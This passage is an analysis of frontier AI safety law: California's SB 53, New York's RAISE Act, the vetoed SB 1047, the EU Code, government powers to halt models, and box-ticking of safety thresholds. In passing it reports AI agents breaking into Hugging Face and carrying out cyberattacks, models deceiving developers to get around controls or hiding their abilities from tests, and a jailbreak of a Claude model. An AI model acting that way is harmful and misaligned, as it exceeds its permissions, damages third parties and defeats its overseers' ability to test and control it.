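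The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, as long as the source isn't another foundation model (a broad category that includes all the models discussed here). A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion because a rival's model already gives the same help. It could still make that argument if its framework has a competitor clause, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, including any exceptions.

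### How New York lost its ban

As the legislature first passed it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. The ban also covered a developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

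Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing to changes. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. Lawmakers replaced much of the text with language from California's law but kept several of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*.

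The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no risk-based ban on releasing a model. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but its details are somewhat stricter. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles its thresholds and safeguards, and the company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Each violation after the first can bring a penalty of up to $3 million.

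One clause in the New York act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers basic information, including ownership and contact details. These conditions don't depend on how dangerous the model is. A developer that doesn't file the statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

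### The bill that California vetoed

New York's original ban resembled one in California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Before training a model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down completely and to state in writing when they would do so. The bill would also have required annual independent audits.

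Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether the developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. This would have put pressure on the least careful developer, but less if the whole industry was careless. The comparison would not have been conclusive, so a developer couldn't have relied on it alone.

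After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different approach. Their work led towards California's current law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Amendments also weakened that bill as it moved through the legislature. An analysis for the California Legislature says they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

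| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE, first passed | SB 53 | RAISE, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered, from specified causes | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage in some cases | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Release at an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
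| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act cover smaller disasters than the original version of New York's RAISE Act did, but they require much less of the developer. An attack that seriously injured 60 people would count under both laws. Under the original version, it would have counted only if it also caused $1 billion in damage.

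### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer finds that its new model can guide a beginner through most of the work of making a pathogen, which crosses the biology threshold in the developer's framework. The framework forbids releasing such a model until the safeguards are adequate. The filters that should block requests for this help are unfinished, and the company wants to release the model in two weeks. It has annual revenue of $20 billion and spent $500 million on computing power to train the model, which took more than 10²⁶ operations.

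In the EU, the developer must assess and mitigate the risk. If it has signed the Code, it must compare the model with its own acceptance criteria and, if the risk is unacceptable, finish the filters or limit access before it proceeds. It could lawfully release a restricted version if the restrictions made the risk acceptable. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has the same duty under the Act to mitigate the risk, but hasn't promised to follow this procedure.

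California would treat the release as a violation because the framework rules it out. The developer could still release the model lawfully if its framework had an exception that applied, such as a competitor clause. It might also rewrite the framework. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a material change and a justification for it within 30 days, but doesn't expressly require publication before a release. A developer might relax its rule, release the model the next day and publish the new rule four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the developer had to comply with the version on its website, and the act doesn't clearly settle the question.

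The developer also wouldn't have to report the test result to California as a critical safety incident. Crossing a threshold doesn't count as one unless something further happens, such as a death or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The public would first learn of the result from the summary published with the release. If the company kept the model in-house, only the Office of Emergency Services would receive a summary of the risk, possibly months later.

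New York's final act works in much the same way. The developer would violate it by ignoring its own framework, but not by releasing a model that the framework allowed.

Under New York's original bill and SB 1047, the developer's own wording would have mattered much less. The Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene, arguing that releasing a model with this skill and half-built filters created an unreasonable risk. The threshold would have been useful evidence because the company itself had decided that models above it needed protection. It wouldn't have been conclusive, since a company may set its threshold low out of caution. Both bills would also have applied to ordinary in-house use of the model.

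None of the four American texts would require the developer to stop training just because the model had crossed the threshold. The EU Code could require it, because its rule on unacceptable risk covers development. A developer's own framework could too, if it included a commitment to stop.

### Would the fines change the decision?

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of this developer's revenue. Suppose that waiting two months to finish the filters would cost it $200 million in lost profit. Even if the developer were certain to be fined the maximum, the fine would hardly affect its decision whether to wait. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a separate violation, so the Attorney General might seek several penalties for one release, but it would take 200 maximum penalties to equal the lost profit.

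The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. That is enough to make waiting the better choice if the developer thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. A company that expected a smaller fine, or a long dispute over whether its safeguards were adequate, might still prefer to release.

In this example, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That is less than the $200 million cost of waiting. But a court order to withdraw the model would also have taken away the income that made the early release attractive, so the fine alone understates the bill's strength.

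Breaking these laws can have consequences beyond a fine. A public finding that a developer ignored its own safety rules could drive away customers and help people who sue over later harm. These effects depend on how much publicity the case gets and are likely to be smallest when the violation seems technical.

### The first disputes over compliance

The first prominent claim under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, meant to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, and the Midas Project said the company didn't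 appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model with a High cyber rating also has long-range autonomy. This means the model can work independently for long periods, which OpenAI didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. OpenAI conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

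OpenAI's reading may be correct. Requiring both abilities makes sense because an AI that can find security flaws but can't act for long without help is less likely to go rogue. But OpenAI clarified the rule in the report accompanying a model whose release depended on it, and judged for itself that the model lacked the necessary autonomy. An outsider who had read only the framework couldn't have been sure which safeguards the company had promised.

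SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the act has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. If a judge accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading would not automatically excuse the release, although it might reduce the penalty. A safety framework isn't a contract, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the rule that courts sometimes use to interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself.

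The same safeguards became controversial again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models for large-scale internal use. The question had become more pressing because models used internally had now done real damage to others.

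That incident also shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage from a break-in at one company is far below SB 53's figure for catastrophic damage. OpenAI would have had to report it as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York's original bill also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The break-in fits that description much better, but New York's final act uses California's definition.

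### Do fixed lines date too quickly?

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered models based on their cost and training compute. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said that methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were evolving rapidly.

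The objection is sound, but it also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its added revenue requirement exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further legislation.

The same objection applies more strongly to New York's final act than to the original version. The original also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. A distilled model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $6 million to train would have been covered if the larger model was. The final act has no such rule, so it would not cover this model, which is below its compute threshold, even if the model had most of the larger model's skill in biology.

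Lawmakers can reduce the problem by providing a way to update the compute threshold. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise its thresholds every year, with the approval of a new board. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The EU can move faster because the Commission may designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ operations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that New York's new office can also make rules, which under the act can include additional reporting requirements.

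A ban on "unreasonable risk" becomes outdated much more slowly than a numerical threshold, because the same words can cover a new kind of model or a better way of testing it. Regulators already apply similar standards to other products. However, a developer may not know whether its release was lawful until after a lawsuit. Lawmakers probably can't avoid this trade-off completely for a risk that nobody can measure well, but they could reduce it by combining a general ban with detailed guidance that an agency keeps current, as SB 1047 would have done.

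### Do self-written lines reward vagueness?

A law that leaves thresholds to developers is much less likely to become outdated, since a company can revise its framework whenever the technology changes. But it may also discourage clear promises, which are more useful than vague ones but carry greater legal risk. For example, suppose two developers release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards. One has promised not to release any model that scores above 60% on a named biology test until an outside team has failed to break its filters. The other has promised only to "apply appropriate mitigations". The Attorney General can easily show that the first developer broke its framework, but will struggle to show the same for the second.

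Some frameworks have moved in this direction. Meta replaced a sentence about stopping development with one about implementing measures, and Anthropic removed its broader promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing doesn't show that the law caused either change, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. But the incentive still exists, and a lawyer advising a developer would probably notice it.

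SB 1047 would have required a company to write its safety protocol objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The second developer's promise would have failed that requirement before any release. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles thresholds, which may have some of the same effect, depending on how the new office and the courts interpret it. SB 53 requires only that a framework describe the company's approach. California could adopt SB 1047's requirement without reviving its ban, and companies would still choose their own thresholds.

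## Who could order a developer to stop?

California's SB 53 gives officials information about a dangerous model but no power to stop a release that the developer's own framework allows. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, describes transparency as a duty to publish safety frameworks and model cards, which are documents that accompany a new model. A company breaks this duty by hiding or misstating something, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

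A power to halt lets someone outside the company stop a model. The European Commission has a version of this power. It can request under Article 93 of the AI Act that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The United States has no statute written for this purpose, but its government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026.

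### What a power to halt needs

An official needs the power to order a developer to stop, a defined condition for using it, and a rule on how much evidence is enough. The official's first decision will often rest on incomplete tests, so the order should expire unless the official can justify it again, and the developer should be able to challenge it.

The official also has to find out whether the developer has obeyed. This is easy for a public release, because any customer can check whether the model is still available. Only the company's own staff can see training and internal use, unless evaluators or inspectors have access. Reporting duties are therefore still useful to a government that can halt a model, since most of its evidence will come from developers' reports.

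### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

Little public information exists about the order's legal basis. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the export control directive cited "national security authorities" but does not name a regulation. Fortune (2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter, and calls the order unprecedented. US export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner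 inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order applied to Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It thought officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique had found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. This account comes from the company under the order, and officials may have known things they did not tell it.

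Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. In its notice, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic gave no reason for the change and mentioned no conditions. The notice doesn't show whether Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards or the government had decided the danger was smaller than it had feared.

The episode shows that a government can have a leading model taken offline within hours, even one that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But it is a flawed precedent for future halts. By Anthropic's account, there was no published trigger, written evidence or end date. The nationality rule was also poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak, which works equally well for an American attacker.

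Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably right if a single narrow jailbreak really was enough, because Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. But it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

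### Three proposals for a proper procedure

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Anthropic's own draft, the AEGIS Act, became public in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report that company representatives had been showing the draft to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft followed the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). That policy paper, published in June, calls for a government agency with authority to act on developers' test results.

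On November 18, California released recommendations for strengthening its law. They include letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A state agency wrote the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and California's emergency services office.

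| | June 2026 directive | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AEGIS draft, as reported | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A national security concern, without details | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three causes | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Who orders the halt | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | State officials |
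| Evidence | Verbal only, according to Anthropic | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Not public | "Compelling" evidence |
| Time limit | None mentioned | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Not public | Until the imminent danger has passed |
| Challenge | None mentioned | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court | The judge rules before the halt begins | A court, while the order stays in force |

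The column on California's trigger and appeal is based on UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises an account by the Anadolu news agency. Anadolu also reported that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain its system.

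### Should an official or a judge decide first?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too immediate. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and Commerce must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

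To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order, based on a written finding, before the provisional order lapses. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. A developer could therefore be idle for up to 135 days before Commerce had to justify the halt again. Until the final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. Anthropic's 18-day suspension would have ended before ordinary judicial review became available, although Anthropic would have received the evidence if it had asked for a hearing.

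Even when reviewing a final order under the FRONTIER Act, a court would mostly check whether the Secretary had reasoned sensibly, not whether the model was dangerous. The court could overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under AEGIS, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could make a developer stop. Federal judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so the bills differ less in speed than in what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. In August, OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra was Critical, but could not rule it out. The FRONTIER Act might allow a temporary halt on that basis, whereas a judge might well refuse one under AEGIS.

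A rough calculation shows when a halt is worth its cost. The invented developer in the previous section lost $200 million by waiting two months, or about $3.3 million a day, so a 45-day halt would cost it $150 million. If the halt would prevent a disaster causing $1 billion in damage, it is worth that cost when the chance of the disaster is above 15%. For a disaster causing $100 billion in damage, the chance need only be above 0.15%. These estimates leave out customers' losses and, more importantly, deaths. A judge who asked whether a catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse many halts that were worth their cost. The case for acting before a court has ruled is therefore strongest for the worst disasters, and it weakens if Commerce raises many false alarms.

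The FRONTIER Act also has much larger penalties than the state laws. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, three times what the invented developer would gain by continuing, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would cover modified copies of the model and, unless it stated otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. This would keep a developer from getting around the order by training a successor on the forbidden model and releasing that instead. But the bill's emergency section includes no inspection power, so Commerce might struggle to learn whether a company had stopped using a model internally.

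### How much danger would be enough?

All three proposals require an imminent danger, but "imminent" can mean different things. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of the harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to be present or impending, but the harm can still be years away. A model that would let beginners make pathogens could qualify on the day the developer finished training it, even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

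Both federal texts set the harm threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that journalists called this a high standard and pointed out that the draft was written by a company it would regulate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* notes that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would fall short. Because neither text gives a probability, a 5% chance of losing $2 billion, an expected loss of $100 million, might justify a halt on financial grounds even though a near-certain loss of $900 million would not.

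The reported AEGIS draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. It applies only to harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. It sets no minimum revenue for emergency orders. Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer only if its models are very large and it has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A small company with a dangerous model could therefore escape a law based on that framework.

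The law firm observes that none of the incidents developers have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials could still have had grounds for an order, because both triggers depend on what might happen next. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, officials could have argued that agents able to escape one test might do far more damage in another. OpenAI could have replied that it had already cut their access to the internet. Because the statute doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, the outcome would have depended on who was judging.

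Other members of Congress have proposed simpler triggers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The evidence of danger would be much clearer by then, but the order would come too late for the first victims. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Nobody would have to prove that a given model was dangerous, but development of harmless models would stop too.

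### Who else could act?

The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only one that any federal official, including the President, could use to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court to block any other attempt. The restriction appears to respond to the June directive, but whether it applies would depend on the government's stated or provable reasons. An administration that said it was concerned about foreign access to sensitive technology could argue that export controls still applied. AEGIS, as reported, goes further and would bar every federal body except the Commerce Department from any role in suspending a model.

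Having only one route to a halt protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it also lets one unwilling official block every halt. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary of Commerce to act but never requires the Secretary to do so. The President can fire the Secretary at any time, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", according to CNA.

States could also order a developer to stop, so the dispute over federal pre-emption (the power of a national law to override state laws) matters here. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It does not list emergency shutdowns, and the rule about a single procedure binds only federal officials. California might therefore keep a power to halt models but lose the audits and reports it would use to decide when to halt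 one.

Industry groups want one national set of AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Governor Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

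Anthropic's draft bill has drawn attention because it would override some state laws, including California's. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent only if Anthropic's bill counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's spokesperson replied to such doubts in general terms, saying the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

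### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of them was law. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have worked on a separate bill about catastrophic risk. Punchbowl reported in July that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold, according to the financial news service Newsquawk. The dispute was reportedly about whether to give the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek injunctions or only require developers to disclose their risks. Anthropic's own draft later included a court-ordered halt, so the company may have objected more to the details of the power than to its existence. Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. In November, Cruz was still only hoping for common ground in the next Congress,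 according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections, starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. She also wanted to extend incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress begins, so she will have to reintroduce hers.

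Trump could veto the bill. With at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the party would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, if every member voted. If Trahan lost Obernolte's support, she could lose other Republican votes too, because some members may follow his lead.

California could move sooner. Legislators could propose bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action when he takes office in January. The new recommendations would build on SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI auditors that Newsom has signed. Licensed evaluators would give the state unredacted findings, and the state would consider assigning evaluators itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Companies would also have to demonstrate that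 they can shut their models down and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. These measures would give the state much better evidence for a shutdown order than it has now.

In the same week, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks its agents carried out. A lawsuit can make a company pay for past harm and may deter future harm, but it is a slow way to stop a model that is already dangerous.

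### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

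The accord does have advantages over a bill that may never pass. It took effect without Congress, and it includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Its auditors may find problems that a company would rather fix than defend. But an auditor who thought a model too dangerous to release could only tell the company, and its directors would then decide whether to release it. In a close race, the directors would face the same incentives as the developers in the two-developer game, with no penalty to change them.

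### Agreements between states

An American order could keep a foreign model out of the American market but could not stop a company in another country from training one. The main proposed answer is an agreement between governments, and scientists from China and the West have already sketched what it might forbid. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

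- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The fifth line protects the others, because tests are of little use on a model that can hide its abilities. To enforce the list, the scientists suggested that governments register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and that international auditors judge whether each country's rules meet a common standard. National regulators would oversee companies, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets.

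None of these lines was binding. In September 2025, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that were operational and backed by robust enforcement. The call left governments to choose the lines, which made it easier to sign but postponed the hardest negotiation. Its organisers suggested a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders could audit, and an independent body to oversee it. With less than a month left, governments had announced nothing that would meet the deadline.

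The most important talks are between the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) used the American name for the talks, while the Chinese statement called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A direct channel could be valuable if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers, since the government under attack might otherwise suspect that it was deliberate. But the two sides announced no limit on what either may build, so there is no breach for anyone to verify.

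### How intrusive would enforcement be?

Some AI researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that enforcing red lines would require unjustifiable surveillance. The strength of this objection depends on what a red line forbids.

A limit on large training runs is the least intrusive to enforce, because such runs need a lot of hardware. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips. Few organisations have that many in one place, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check records of how their owners used them without reading anyone's messages.

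Even this depends on knowing where the chips are. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. If all of them performed like the chip in the example, losing track of just over 3% would be enough to miss one such training run. They also describe months of investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that Commerce agents suspected of smuggling chips. Knowing a chip's location isn't enough either. In November, Commerce had to issue a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

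The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, the same ability would need only about 360 chips after four years, and many companies and universities have that many. Inspectors would then have to either visit thousands of ordinary computer rooms or let dangerous training runs go ahead, which would make the researchers' objection much harder to answer.

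Red lines on how people use a model are intrusive because someone has to look at what users ask for. Anthropic already keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this has a real downside with customers. The June directive raised the different problem of identifying users, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. An international ban on certain uses could require similar checks on a much larger scale, and some governments would welcome an excuse to collect the information.

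To enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement, inspectors would need to monitor how developers use their own computers. California's recommendations include a modest version, in which developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. This would expose trade secrets more than personal information, and it would affect a few companies instead of millions of users. But the state would rely on the developers' own figures, and a company close to a cap would have good reason to classify some of its automated research as something else.

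## When does a threshold become a box-ticking exercise?

A cap on recursive self-improvement that relies on the developer's own figures might produce reports but do very little to restrain the developer. Some respondents to the November 2024 survey warned similarly that compliance with thresholds in general could turn into box-ticking, where a company meets the form of a requirement without lowering the risk behind it. A company can do this without lying, by running every test in its safety framework, writing up the results, collecting the right signatures, and then releasing a model as dangerous as the one it would have released anyway.

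### How a threshold stops working

A threshold can't constrain anyone if it is worded so loosely that no result would clearly breach it. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, a model crosses the cyber threshold when it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm "at severe scale". Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

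Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2 of its policy that the right level for a cyber threshold was unclear, and it dropped the category in version 3.0, although it kept testing for cyber capabilities. Two months later it withheld its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic evidently didn't need a written threshold to be cautious, but releasing Mythos would not have breached any cyber threshold in its policy.

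A company can also choose the tests it expects to pass. Suppose there are ten plausible tests for a dangerous skill, and a dangerous model gives alarming results on four of them. The framework requires three tests but doesn't name them. If an outsider picks three at random, there is a 17% chance that all three look reassuring. A company that tries all ten first can guarantee that outcome by choosing three of the six reassuring ones. Its staff may sincerely think they are choosing fairly, because there is usually some reason to call an alarming test unrealistic.

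Even a well-chosen test can lose its value. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people treat it as a target. Suppose an employer's hiring tool advances 120 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women to an interview. The ratio between the two rates is 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The employer can reach 0.8 by interviewing six more women. If it then rejects all six, it has passed the test without bringing any woman closer to a job. Similarly, a developer can improve its model's test score by training it to refuse the requests on a known list, even if the model still answers new requests of the same kind.

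Finally, a company may write its assessment after it has decided to proceed. Every fact in the document can be correct, but its author is looking for reasons to go ahead, so an awkward finding leads to more explanation instead of a delay. This kind of box-ticking is the hardest to detect from outside because the document may look just like an honest one. Outsiders would need to know whether the company set its standard before it saw the results. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards adequate in the same post, which leaves the order uncertain.

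### What the published frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard, and wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others reviewed all the scores.

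Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Score from copying every leading practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
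| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because AI companies are judged by the standards of industries that have had decades to develop their methods. That excuse is strongest for risk analysis, where even the best practices combined score only 39%. It is weak for governance, because AI companies can appoint risk officers and internal auditors, as banks and airlines have long done, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

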